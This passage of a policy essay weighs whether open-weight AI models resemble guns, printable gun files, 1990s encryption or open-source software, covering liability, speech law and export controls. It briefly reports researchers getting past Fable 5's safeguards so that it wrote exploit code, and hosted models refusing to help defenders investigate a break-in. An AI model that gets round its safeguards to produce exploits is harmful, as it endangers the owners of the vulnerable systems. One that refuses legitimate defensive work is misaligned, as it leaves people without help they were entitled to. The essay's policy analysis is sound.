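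If open weights were banned, people could still use hosted models for defence. Relying on a hosted model is a little like relying on the police instead of owning a gun, because the provider may refuse to help, as Hugging Face found when it investigated its break-in. Defenders would lose less from a ban if providers learned to recognise them.

### The evidence on guns

Researchers disagree about how often Americans use guns to defend themselves. In 1995 the criminologists Gary Kleck and Marc Gertz estimated about 2.5 million defensive uses a year from a telephone survey of some 5,000 adults. The government's survey of crime victims gives figures of roughly 60,000 to 100,000. Kleck and Gertz's estimate is based on about 1.3% of the people they surveyed, so a few false reports could inflate it greatly. There were then some 190 million American adults, so if one in a hundred wrongly reported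 a recent defensive use, the estimate would rise by 1.9 million. The government's survey may undercount, because interviewers ask about self-defence only after someone has reported a crime.

The argument over whether letting more people carry guns deters crime has followed a similar course. In 1997 the economists John Lott and David Mustard compared American counties from 1977 to 1992. They concluded that murders fell by about 8% where states made it easy to get a permit to carry a concealed gun. Critics replied that the crack epidemic had hit several states with strict laws especially hard, which made the other states look better. A National Research Council committee re-examined the data in 2004 and found that small changes to the statistical model changed the results. It concluded that the evidence did not show an effect in either direction, though one member dissented from the conclusion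 about murder.

Later work mostly supports the opposite conclusion. In 2019 John Donohue and colleagues compared each state that had relaxed its rules with a weighted mix of states that had not. Ten years after the change, violent crime was 13% to 15% higher than expected from the comparison.

RAND, an American research institute, has reviewed the research on gun laws several times since 2018 in *The Science of Gun Policy*. In recent editions, it concludes that laws making carry permits easier to get probably increase homicides. Some of its strongest evidence shows that penalising adults who leave guns within reach of children reduces suicides and accidental shootings among the young. It also found moderate evidence that background checks by dealers reduce gun homicides. For many other laws and outcomes, it found too few sound studies to reach a conclusion.

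This record counts against citing guns as proof that arming everyone makes people safer. It doesn't show that open models will make people less safe, and even conclusive evidence about guns wouldn't settle whether AI favours offence or defence, because the mechanisms are different. An armed resident is supposed to deter burglars, who can't tell which houses are defended and might get shot. A hacker in another country faces no such danger from the victim's AI model. Defenders benefit from a model mainly by using it to find and repair software flaws, and one repair can protect everyone who installs it, which can be far more people than a gun owner could protect.

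### The gun or the file?

People can make some guns at home with a 3D printer and a digital design file. Model weights are more like the file than the gun in the ways that matter for publication.

| Feature | A gun | A file for printing a gun | Published weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversibility | Police can seize it and the state can buy it back | Nobody can recall it | Nobody can recall them |
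| Cost of copying | Each one takes materials and work | Almost nothing | Almost nothing |
| Scarce inputs | Few in the United States | A printer, materials and some skill | Computing power, which people can rent; for some harms, a laboratory too |
| Available substitutes | Other guns, legal or stolen | Ordinary guns and other files | Hosted models and other open models |
| Offence–defence balance | Disputed | The same as for guns | Disputed, and different for each threat |
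| Breadth of legitimate use | Hunting, sport, self-defence | Hobby and research | Very wide |
| Visibility | Serial numbers and dealers' records, but many hidden owners | Hard to see, and so is the gun | Hard to see |

Open models resemble guns in who owns them and how they are used. Large numbers of private people own them, nearly all of these owners do no harm with them, and the same gun or model can be used for good or bad purposes.

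The firearms analogy fails on scale and on recall. A gunman can be in only one place, while one person with enough rented computing power can run many copies of a model to attack a thousand networks at once. After a mass shooting in 1996, Australia bought back and destroyed about 650,000 guns, perhaps a fifth of the country's total. Researchers still argue about how many lives this saved, but it did remove those guns. Deleting a fifth of all copies of a model would achieve nothing, because people could make new copies from the rest.

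A gun file is still an imperfect match for model weights. Like a genome, it has to be turned into something physical, and it produces only a weapon, while a model can also summarise a contract or translate a letter. Most people would therefore lose far more from a ban on a general model than from a ban on a gun file.

Background checks, like prescriptions, would work poorly for files, whether model weights or gun designs, because one approved user can supply everyone else. They work much better for hosted models, where the provider can also cut off a customer's access later, which a gun dealer cannot do after a sale.

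### Rights and their limits

A right to own guns does not cover every weapon. In 2008 the Supreme Court recognised an individual right to keep a gun at home, but it also endorsed long-standing bans on "dangerous and unusual" weapons and conditions on commercial sales. In Noahpinion's *If AI is a weapon, why don't we regulate it like one?*, the economics writer Noah Smith used these limits to argue for regulation. He observed that Americans can own a gun but not a tank with a working main gun, and asked why anyone may use AI agents, which he expects to become more dangerous than either, without a licence. (Federal law does allow some private owners to register such a gun, so the law is more graded than he suggests.)

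Smith also gave the best reply to his own question. He argued that people are allowed to own cars, even though someone can drive one into a crowd, because controlling cars like guns would wreck the economy, and that the same could be true of AI. His main example was a teenager who tricks a hosted Anthropic agent into helping with a biological attack, so his argument is about powerful AI in general and gives no particular reason to single out open weights.

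Some American legislators want a right to use computers that is as strong as the right to own a gun. Keith Ammon, who proposed an amendment to New Hampshire's constitution, said the right to compute was "like the freedom of the press or the Second Amendment", according to Pluribus News' *Right to compute bills push back on AI regulation*. He got the idea from Steve Cobb, a former New Hampshire resident who was particularly worried by SB 1047, a bill that California's legislature passed in 2024 to regulate the most expensive AI models.

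The Montana Legislature passed the first such law, the *Right to Compute Act*, in 2025. The state and its towns may now restrict private ownership or use of computing for lawful purposes only if the restriction is "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored" to a compelling public interest. The act covers software and machine learning as well as hardware. Despite Ammon's comparison, it relies on the rights to property and free expression, not on the right to bear arms. MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* identifies the act's test as strict scrutiny, the toughest standard American courts apply. Since 2022 the Supreme Court has instead judged gun laws by whether they fit the country's historical tradition of regulating firearms. That test would be hard to apply to AI, which has no such history.

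The act would give someone in Montana a good argument against a state ban on running a downloaded model. It less clearly protects publishing one, because its text refers to owning and using. It does not change federal law. The James Madison Institute's *Safeguarding Computational Liberty in America* notes that Ohio legislators have introduced a similar bill. A model bill from the American Legislative Exchange Council, which drafts legislation for states, is nearly identical to Montana's, according to R Street Institute's *‘Right-to-Compute’ Laws May Be Coming to Your State This Year*.

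### Who pays for misuse?

Like gun policy, SB 1047 raised the question of when the maker of a legal product should be liable for a crime that someone else commits with it. Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher, compared models to electric motors, which go into both blenders and guided bombs. From the New World's *Stop Losing on AI Liability* quotes his argument that motor manufacturers would close or make motors too small to be useful if the law made them liable for every harmful use.

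The bill was narrower than that, applying only to models that cost over $100 million in computing power to train. According to the California Assembly's analysis, developers needed a way to shut down only the models they controlled, so downloaded copies would not contain a kill switch. The final version required developers to take reasonable care against catastrophes and did not make them pay for every misuse.

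Open-model developers still had reason to worry about SB 1047. Jon Askonas of the Foundation for American Innovation said they would assume "indefinite liability for any adversarial re-training of their model", according to Chamber of Progress' *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*. Under the bill's final text, the original developer kept its duties for a modified copy unless someone else had spent more than $10 million on retraining it. Removing a model's safeguards costs far less, so the developer would have had to plan for other people doing so. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill.

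Some of its supporters wanted to go further. A commentary published by LawAI argued for strict liability, under which a developer pays for the harm its model causes even if it was careful. Suppose a release earns the developer $50 million, brings everyone else $500 million of benefits, and has a 1% chance of causing $10 billion of harm. The expected harm is $100 million, so the release is worthwhile overall, but a developer that had to pay for all the harm would not publish the model. If the developer had only $1 billion to lose, its expected cost would be just $10 million, and it would publish even if no one else benefited. Strict liability therefore suits hosted models better than published ones, because a provider can charge customers for the risk. Compulsory insurance would help with developers too small to pay.

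Congress chose the opposite policy for guns. Dozens of cities sued gun makers around the turn of the century over the cost of shootings, and in 2005 the Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act barred most such suits. One of its exceptions covers companies that "knowingly violated" a law on selling or marketing guns, as Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Smith & Wesson Brands, Inc. v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025) explains. Families of children killed at Sandy Hook Elementary School used that exception to sue Remington over its advertising, and settled for $73 million in 2022.

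Mexico tried the same approach when it sued seven gun manufacturers and a distributor, alleging that they kept supplying American dealers they knew were selling to traffickers. In June 2025 the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that these allegations were not enough to show that the companies had aided the illegal sales. Just Security's *SCOTUS Rules for Gun Manufacturers in Mexico Suit But Denies Blanket Immunity* stresses that other suits remain possible. According to the Federalist Society, Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson wrote separately that Congress had meant to leave gun regulation to legislatures rather than courts.

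Like the gun makers in Mexico's case, a developer that publishes a general-purpose model knowing that some strangers will misuse it would probably not count as an accomplice to their crimes. But Mexico had to prove complicity only because the 2005 act had ruled out claims that are easier to prove. The act does not cover AI developers, so a victim could still sue one for negligence. The act also protects gun makers in a market where licensed dealers check buyers, whereas nobody checks who downloads a model from a public website.

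### Controlling files and kits

The closest legal precedent for restricting model weights is the dispute over files for printable guns. In 2013 Defense Distributed, a Texas company founded by Cody Wilson, published files for a plastic pistol. The State Department ordered it to take them down under export rules, but people had reportedly downloaded them about 100,000 times in two days, and copies stayed on other websites. The company sued, and in 2018 the federal government agreed in a settlement to let it publish the files. Several states sued to stop this.

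In November 2018, New Jersey made it a crime to give such files to anyone in the state who is not a licensed gun manufacturer. The company challenged the law and lost in the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, in February 2026. Judge Krause (2026), in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, wrote that the First Amendment protects some computer code but not "purely functional code" with no expressive use. The company had not described its files in enough detail for the court to tell which kind they were, and had declined a chance to amend its complaint.

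Everytown Law's *In Groundbreaking Decision, Third Circuit Finds No Constitutional Barrier* (2026) treats the ruling as confirmation that states may regulate the files. The Second Amendment Foundation was a plaintiff alongside the company, and its *SAF Files Petition for Rehearing in New Jersey 3D Printing Lawsuit* (2026) attributes the loss largely to technicalities. Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) argues that the ruling improved technology companies' chances of protecting their code as speech. The older dispute over encryption did much to shape the question of whether code is protected in this way. In August the plaintiffs asked the Supreme Court to hear the case, and in September the Court told New Jersey to respond (Edwards, 2026, *SCOTUS Directs New Jersey AG to Respond in 'Code Is Speech' Case*).

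The litigation shows that a law against a file can limit how a known publisher distributes it. Defense Distributed now screens visitors to its website and refuses files to unlicensed people in New Jersey and to anyone outside the United States. Known publishers usually obey courts, and Meta or Nvidia would too. But the law cannot retrieve the copies from 2013, and it can do little to stop an anonymous person from posting them again.

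Kits of gun parts are easier to regulate because someone has to make and ship each one. American police reported more than 25,000 suspected homemade guns in 2022, up from fewer than 2,000 in 2017, though part of the increase came from better reporting. Many of the guns came from kits sold without a serial number or a background check. In 2022 the federal firearms agency issued a rule treating some of these kits as guns, and the Supreme Court upheld it 7–2 in *Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025). The 1968 Gun Control Act covers things that people can readily convert into a working gun, and the majority held that at least some kits qualify.

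The same reasoning would support judging an open model by what it can do once someone has removed its safeguards. Requiring this would take a new law, because the Court was interpreting a statute about guns. The law would also have to apply the test before publication, because the publisher of a model's weights has no part in the copies that other people make, whereas a kit seller can put a serial number on every kit and check every buyer.

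## Is restricting AI models like restricting encryption?

Critics of export controls on AI models compare them with the "crypto wars" of the 1990s, when the American government tried to stop strong encryption from spreading and then largely gave up. The State Department's export rules, which it used in 2013 against files for printable guns, had once covered encryption software too. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used its own export rules to bar foreign nationals from two of Anthropic's AI models.

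### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share an underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the general public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted defenders. On 12 June, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to suspend access. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order covered every foreign national inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

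The letter did not explain the danger. Anthropic later wrote in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that Amazon researchers had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code that exploited a flaw. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, reports David Sacks's account of the government's side, which was that the bypass made a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused either to fix it or to withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that every model it tested could write the same code, including its small Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7. This argument about marginal risk is a good one if the tests were fair, but Anthropic ran them itself. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, called the facts murky.

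On 26 June the government let a set of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. After a Commerce Department review, it lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*), and the public got Fable 5 back the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that it says blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also stops more harmless programming requests. It also promised government testers earlier access to powerful new models and their safeguards. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote on X that officials had worked with the company to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests (Fortune, 2026).

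The order's legality is doubtful. Under American export rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country counts as an export to that person's home country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that answering a prompt releases no technology, because the user never sees the weights or the code, and that officials have long treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules. The government could reply that a rival can copy a model by distillation, but the same rules do not count giving a foreigner a finished program as such an export, even though a skilled engineer can work out the source code from it. In January the House had passed a bill to extend export law to remote access, which Rozenshtein takes as a sign that existing law did not clearly cover it. One company sued on 23 June, and the government withdrew the order a week later.

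Both models were hosted, so the episode provides little direct evidence about open release. Officials could cut off access worldwide within hours, and restore it just as easily, because one company held the weights. They could not have done this with a model that people had already downloaded.

The order did give foreign customers a reason to prefer open models. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, point out that Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the next day and advertised it as free of borders. They call this a response to the order, but only the advertising can have been, since nobody trains such a model overnight. They also report that on OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to models, Chinese open models rose from under 2% of traffic in late 2024 to about 61% of usage among the top models in 2026. Most of the reasons for that rise must predate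 the order.

### How the United States tried to control encryption

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. A key is a number, and each extra bit doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper has to try. For most of the twentieth century, the main users of strong encryption were armies and spies. In the late 1970s, academics published methods that let two strangers agree on a secret key over a line that others are listening to, and businesses began to want encryption too.

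American law listed encryption software as a munition, alongside tanks and missiles, so exporting it required a licence from the State Department. From 1992, software companies could get quick approval for products with keys of up to 40 bits, short enough for an intelligence agency to break.

In June 1991 Phil Zimmermann, a programmer in Colorado, gave away Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a program that let ordinary people encrypt email strongly. Someone put it on the internet, and people abroad soon had copies. Federal investigators spent about three years examining whether Zimmermann had exported a munition without a licence, and closed the case in January 1996 without charging him. By then MIT Press had published PGP's source code as a book. The export rules did not cover books, so volunteers in Europe were able to scan more than 6,000 printed pages of a later version's code and rebuild the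 program.

The government also tried to make encryption it could read. In April 1993 the Clinton administration announced the Clipper chip, which encrypted telephone calls with an 80-bit key. Each chip had its own master key, and two federal agencies would each hold half of it and give the halves to police who had legal authority for a wiretap. Every call began with a block of data containing the key for that call, encrypted with the chip's master key. The chip at the other end would not work unless the block passed a 16-bit checksum test.

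Matt Blaze of AT&T Bell Laboratories showed in 1994 why this did not work. A 16-bit checksum has only 65,536 possible values, so a caller could generate random blocks until one passed, which took less than an hour. The call would still be strongly encrypted, but the police would find nothing useful in the block. Hardly anyone outside the government bought Clipper phones anyway, and foreign customers had an obvious reason not to want a phone whose keys were held by the US government.

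Meanwhile Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, was fighting the licence requirement in court. The State Department had refused to let him publish the source code of Snuffle, an encryption program he had written, or the academic paper describing it, as Rozenshtein (2024) recounts in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*. A district judge ruled that both were speech. In 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, agreed about the source code, reasoning that cryptographers use code to express ideas to one another much as mathematicians use equations. The case, *Bernstein v. United States*, is famous for that opinion, which has no legal force because the full court withdrew it to rehear the case. The government loosened its rules before the rehearing, and no final ruling followed.

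The government relaxed the controls in stages. In late 1996 it moved commercial encryption from the munitions list to the Commerce Department's less restrictive list, and let companies export 56-bit products for two years if they promised to add a way for the government to recover keys. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, the civil-liberties group that represented Bernstein, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a 56-bit key in under three days. Officials dropped the key-recovery condition for 56-bit products that year. From January 2000, companies could sell consumer products with keys of any length to most countries after a single review, and programmers could post source code online if they told the government where it was.

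The lawsuits were only part of the reason. American software companies were losing sales, online shopping needed secure payments, and more than half the House supported a bill to end most of the controls. A 1999 survey by researchers at George Washington University found 805 encryption products made in 35 countries outside the United States, so the controls no longer did much to stop anyone from getting encryption.

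### What export-grade encryption left behind

While the 40-bit limit lasted, companies such as Netscape, which made the leading web browser, built two versions of their products, one with 128-bit keys for Americans and a weak "export-grade" one for everyone else. A computer that could try every 40-bit key in one second would need 2⁸⁸ seconds, or about ten billion billion years, to try every 128-bit key.

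A browser in Paris still had to connect to a bank in New York, so servers supported both strong and weak encryption. Many still supported the weak kind fifteen years after anyone needed it, because removing old options can break something and leaving them in seemed harmless.

In March 2015 researchers published an attack called FREAK. An attacker who controlled part of the network, such as a café's wireless router, could alter the browser's opening message to make it request export-grade encryption. A server that still supported this encryption would send back a weak 512-bit key. (This kind of key must be much longer than the 40-bit kind to be equally strong.) Because of a bug, many browsers accepted the weak key even though they hadn't asked for it. Breaking the key took less than a day and about $100 of rented computing power, and many servers kept using the same key for weeks. At first,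 more than a third of the encrypted websites that browsers trusted, including the National Security Agency's, were vulnerable.

Logjam, a similar attack on another method of agreeing on keys, followed in May. This time the flaw was in the protocol itself, so the attack could also work against browsers without bugs. About 8% of the million most popular websites were vulnerable. Most of them used one of a few standard numbers. After spending about a week preparing for one of those numbers, the researchers could break an individual connection that used it in a minute or two.

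Neither attack is known to have led to large-scale crime, but both show how a rule meant to weaken foreigners' security can weaken everyone's, including the rule-makers' own, long after the rule has ended.

This part of the history applies to some AI proposals much better than to others. Export-grade encryption survived because strong and weak products had to work together. A company that keeps its weights private doesn't leave a weak option inside anyone else's software. But a law requiring a remote kill switch in every AI chip would build in a deliberate weakness, much as Clipper and the 40-bit limit did. The switch would stay in the hardware for years, and a hostile state that learned to trigger it could shut down hospitals and banks. Russell and Lessig, who hope for locks of this kind, would need to explain why theirs would be safer.

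### Do controls bind only defenders?

In *America Should Out-Open China*, Coin Center, an American group that lobbies for cryptocurrency, presents the debate over open models as a repeat of the crypto wars. It argues that the Clipper chip would have weakened security only for people who obeyed the law, because criminals and hostile states would have used the strong encryption that already existed elsewhere. It calls safety rules with this effect "friendly fire" and cites the Hugging Face break-in, where hosted models refused to help the investigators. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, critics of the June order similarly said it had "taken the best models away from defenders".

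Alex Gladstein of the Human Rights Foundation makes a related argument in *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom*, published in the Journal of Democracy. A dissident who plans a protest with ChatGPT or Claude sends her plans to a company, which a government can order to hand them over. She may also lack a credit card the company accepts. If she runs an open-weight model on her own laptop, nobody else sees her questions.

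Gladstein's example is the closest parallel between encryption and open weights. Human-rights workers used PGP in the 1990s to hide the names of witnesses, and a private copy of a model protects its user in much the same way. But the example supports publishing models that are good enough to plan a protest, which need not be good at hacking. Gladstein also wants models more capable than the small ones that run on a phone, because those are too weak for the AI assistants that activists need. Nobody has shown how to reliably make a model a capable assistant without also making it a capable hacker.

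Coin Center's argument is broader and relies on more assumptions. It holds only if attackers have an equally good alternative and defenders would lose something they cannot replace, both of which were true of encryption.

| Feature | Strong encryption software | Published weights |
|---|---|---|
| Reversibility | Nobody can recall it | Nobody can recall them |
| Cost of copying | Almost nothing | Almost nothing |
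| Scarce inputs | An ordinary computer is enough | Computing power, which people can rent; for some harms, a laboratory too |
| Available substitutes | Foreign products, or a new program written from published mathematics | Hosted models and other open models, but very few organisations can train a new one |
| Offence–defence balance | Strongly favours defence | Disputed, and different for each threat |
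| Breadth of legitimate use | Banking, shopping, private messages | Very wide |
| Visibility | Hard to see who has it | Hard to see |

Encryption and model weights share four or five of these features, including the two people usually mention, copying and recall. But they differ on the two that did most to make encryption controls pointless.

One difference is how easily someone else can supply the same thing. Zimmermann wrote PGP largely by himself, from mathematics that anyone could read in a library. In the mid-1990s activists wore T-shirts printed with a few lines of strong encryption code, which made each shirt a munition under the rules. The blogger Alec Muffett dismissed Rozenshtein's essay on speech as "poppycock" and predicted that people would print model weights on T-shirts by 2026. But GLM-5.2 has 744 billion weights, and even at one character per weight and 5,000 characters per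 page, a printed copy would fill about 149 million pages.

Published papers on how language models work don't help a hobbyist much in building a powerful one, because training is the expensive part. Like the slogan about outlaws and guns, Coin Center's argument therefore holds for abilities that public models already have, but not for new ones.

Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategy, objected that frontier AI needs far more capital than ordinary software. Coin Center replied that the internet also needed huge investments in cables and data centres, yet its basic protocols stayed open and companies made their money elsewhere. This reasonably answers who would pay for open models. But the high cost of training weakens Coin Center's case on enforcement, because a government can find a company that spends billions of dollars on training much more easily than it could find every programmer who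 understood encryption.

The other difference is what the technology does for an attacker. Encryption lets criminals hide what they say, and ransomware gangs use it to lock their victims' files, but it doesn't break into anyone's computer. Its mathematics also heavily favours the defender, because adding a bit to a key doubles the eavesdropper's work and adds almost none for the user. Nobody has found a comparable rule for AI models. Third Way's *Open-Source AI is a National Security Imperative* cites encryption as proof that America can live with an open technology that frustrates its government. The example supports that claim to a point, but America could live with encryption partly because encryption itself is defensive.

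Coin Center accepts that open models will help some criminals but thinks concentrated power is more dangerous. It would rather punish people for misusing tools than control who gets them. That position depends on values as much as on evidence. The history of encryption can't settle the question, because encryption never gave one person the means to harm thousands of others quickly.

### Is publishing weights a form of speech?

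If publishing weights is speech, American courts could strike down a ban on it whether or not the ban would work. People who make this argument usually cite *Bernstein* and two later cases. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit also held that the First Amendment covers encryption source code. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit held the same for a program that removed copy protection from DVDs, but upheld an order against distributing it because the order targeted what the code did.

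Rozenshtein concludes that there is no general right to distribute weights. The *Bernstein* judges protected source code because people write and read it to exchange ideas. Nobody writes weights, and a skilled engineer learns nothing from reading several billion numbers without running the model or analysing them by computer. Rozenshtein also rejects the idea that anything informative counts as speech, and borrows an example from the law professor Orin Kerr, in which handing someone a new padlock may be the best way to explain it but doesn't make the padlock speech.

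Rozenshtein allows two exceptions. If someone posted weights to protest regulation, the First Amendment would apply, though the government could still win. Users may also have a right to run models, just as the government could not ban a video game merely because its program file isn't speech. He thinks this right seldom requires access to weights, since most people use hosted models. But a hosted model is a poor substitute for someone who needs privacy, like Gladstein's dissident.

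Rozenshtein, Peter Salib and Doni Bloomfield applied the argument to SB 1047 in Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*. They expect courts to use intermediate scrutiny even if weights are partly expressive. Under that test, a law must serve an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech and burden speech no more than necessary. They compare a safety rule to a ban on open fires in a dry year, which is lawful even though it temporarily stops protesters from burning effigies. They agree that courts should reject a law forbidding AI systems to criticise the government.

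Paradis (2024), in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*, gives the fullest reply. Paradis, a lawyer who also teaches at Columbia, distinguishes an AI system's algorithms, which are instructions, from its weights, which are data. He argues that a language model's weights represent a huge collection of speech that people carefully selected. A model trained only on Fox News transcripts would give very different answers from one trained only on MSNBC's, so the choice of material expresses a point of view, much as an editor's does. He adds that it doesn't matter that people can't read weights, since they can't read the pits on a compact disc either. Paradis therefore wants regulations on these models to face strict scrutiny, the test in Montana's computing law, though he notes that the government sometimes passes this test in national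 security cases.

Paradis is right that unreadability can't decide the question, or recorded music would have no protection. The comparison between a disc and a model is less convincing, because a disc plays back the songs that someone put on it, while a model can write a working exploit that appears nowhere in its training data. A law against releasing models with that ability would target the exploit and would apply equally to a model trained on Fox News and one trained on MSNBC. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) also predicts that the First Amendment will protect a model's algorithms but not its weights. The Third Circuit's 2026 ruling on gun files supports that view because it denied protection to purely functional code. However, a language model has many more expressive uses than a gun file, so a court could treat the two differently.

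The case for protecting a model's answers is stronger. Barthold (2026), in *AI + 1A*, bases it on people's right to receive information and on the editorial choices companies make in selecting training data and setting guardrails. This argument would matter a great deal if a government tried to censor those answers. It gives less support for publishing the model itself, because people can receive the same answers from a hosted model.

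In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but recommends that any system for licensing them include First Amendment protections. This is sensible, because including them would be less of a burden than losing the whole system in court. The Supreme Court set out these protections in a 1965 case about film censorship in Maryland, requiring the censor to decide quickly, go to court to defend a refusal, and carry the burden of proof. The letter that Anthropic received in June 2026 had no such protections. It took effect at once, gave no details and set no date for a decision. A similar letter that forbade a company to publish weights would be much easier to challenge than a statute with clear standards and a deadline.

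### Export controls on weights

The United States once had a rule requiring licences to export model weights, but never enforced it. The Biden administration announced the AI Diffusion Rule on 13 January 2025. Most of it concerned chips, but it also required a licence to export the weights of closed models above a computing-power threshold, as Reason magazine reported. Exporters had until 15 May to comply. The Trump administration rescinded the rule two days before that deadline, saying it stifled innovation.

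The rule deliberately left out published weights, as Lennart Heim, then at RAND, explained on a Lawfare podcast. Officials judged that the benefits of open models outweighed the risks at the time. They also exempted any closed model weaker than the best open one, since restricting it would achieve nothing if people could already download a stronger model. Under this marginal-risk reasoning, each stronger open release would have raised the level at which the controls began.

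Because published weights were exempt, a company that sent its weights privately to one customer in Brazil would have needed a licence, but a company that posted them online for everyone, including the Chinese army, would not. The encryption rules likewise required a licence for a disk but not for the book. Exempting published material makes some sense because it keeps licensing officials from controlling public speech. But it also means that export law in its usual form can protect a secret but can't stop someone from publishing it.

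Harvard Law Review notes that the general exemption for published software still exists, and it would fit a downloadable model better than it fits Fable 5. To stop American companies from publishing weights, the US government would therefore have to narrow the exemption and defend the change against the argument from *Bernstein*. The change would not stop Chinese laboratories from publishing their weights.

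### Did the government lose the crypto wars?

In the crypto wars of the 1990s, nearly nine years passed between PGP's release and the rules of January 2000. During that time, most software sold abroad had encryption that a well-equipped government could break. Many Americans used the weak versions too, because some companies preferred to sell one product everywhere and because the strong version of a browser often took extra steps to download. Yet advocates of open models tend to remember the crypto wars as an inevitable victory, now that strong encryption is in every phone and the controls look absurd.

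The controls were only one cause of the delay. As late as early 2017, only about half of the web pages opened in Firefox loaded over an encrypted connection. Certificates cost money, encryption was a nuisance to set up, and few customers asked for it. Still, the controls let the National Security Agency eavesdrop easily for years longer than it otherwise could have, and documents leaked by Edward Snowden in 2013 showed that it went on weakening commercial encryption by other means. Some controls also remain. American companies still have to classify many encryption products, report some of them, and keep them out of embargoed countries.

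The controls failed almost at once against anyone determined to have strong encryption, including spies, organised criminals and careful dissidents, who could all get PGP, but they worked for years against people who used whatever came with their computer. The familiar lesson that governments can't control information that people can copy is therefore too simple.

That kept encryption from the wrong people, because encryption protects whoever has it, and those who went without were mostly harmless. Delaying access to a model that is good at hacking could affect different people. A foreign intelligence service may train its own model or steal one, much as it could write its own encryption. An ordinary ransomware gang can't, so it has to wait until someone publishes a model of that quality. Software companies can use that time to repair flaws, as they could between Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3.

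The delay is useful only if defenders have the model while attackers don't. The government's order cut off both groups' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for two weeks in June 2026.

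## Are open-weight models like open-source software?

Zimmermann gave PGP away with its source code so that other people could check it. Many programmers think this is the best way to develop any software. The most common argument for open models is that the same is true of AI, and the people who make it most often cite Linux as an example.

### Zuckerberg's argument from Linux

Linux is an operating system, the basic software that a computer's other programs depend on. Linus Torvalds, a student in Helsinki, began it in 1991 and put the code online for anyone to use and improve. At the time, large companies sold their own versions of Unix, an older operating system, and kept most of the code secret. Linux has since replaced nearly all of those versions.

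When Meta published its Llama 3.1 model in July 2024, Mark Zuckerberg predicted in an open letter that AI would develop the way Linux had. He wrote that Linux first became popular because developers could change the code freely and it cost less, and that it later became more advanced and secure than closed Unix. He expected open models to be safer than closed ones because more people could examine them. He also had a commercial reason, since Apple's rules had limited what Meta could build for the iPhone and he didn't want to depend on a rival's AI in the same way.

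Nvidia's open letter of July 2026 relied on the same history. So does *Model Panic*, an article from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank. It notes that Linux runs more than 96% of the top million servers and all of the 500 fastest supercomputers, and argues that scrutiny by many people makes software more reliable than any single institution could make it in private. Bedor (2026) makes an economic case in *The Arguments Against Open Source AI are Very Bad*. A company like Uber needs programming languages, web servers and databases, but customers don't choose Uber for these, so it makes sense for Uber to share the work on them with competitors. Bedor thinks AI models could become another shared layer.

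These writers make claims about security, the speed of innovation and dependence on a few firms. Linux may be a good guide to only some of these claims. How good a guide it is depends largely on what outsiders can do with the files a developer publishes.

### What counts as open source?

Programmers write source code in a language that people can read. Another program translates it into machine code, which a computer can run but people can hardly read. If a company releases only the machine code, outsiders can run the program but will struggle to see how it works or to change it.

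The Open Source Initiative, an American non-profit, has maintained the standard definition of open-source software since 1998 and published one for AI in October 2024. Its *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better* (2026) explains that people must be free to use, study, modify and share a system without asking permission. The developer therefore has to publish the weights, the code that trained the model, and either the training data or a detailed account of how it built the dataset. Some free-software campaigners think even this is too lenient, because it lets developers withhold the training data.

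Weights alone don't meet the definition. A person who has them can run and adapt a model, but can't check its training data or retrain it from scratch. Licences often fall short too. *Open-Access AI* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2024) compares the licence of Meta's Llama 3.2 with the rules for open-source software. The licence banned certain uses and required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to get Meta's permission, and the rules allow neither restriction. Meta could have removed these terms without changing the model. The harder problem was a rule that developers must publish source code in the form a programmer would choose for making changes, which Meta could not meet while it kept the training data private. A permissive licence, such as the one on GLM-5.2's weights, doesn't solve this problem, because it covers only what the developer has published.

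Weights are still more useful than machine code, because fine-tuning can change them cheaply and without the original data. A hospital can fine-tune a model to use its own format, but it would have great trouble making a similar change to a word processor that came without source code. Fine-tuning can't, however, rebuild the model on different data. Nobel and colleagues compare this to eating a cake and trying to work out the recipe.

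### Who can build the next version?

Intel and AMD both write code that makes Linux work well on their chips. They send it to the Linux maintainers, and if the maintainers accept it, every Linux user benefits. Developers who dislike a project's direction can copy the code and develop it separately, which programmers call a fork. Apple built the core of its Mac operating system partly from other people's open-source code.

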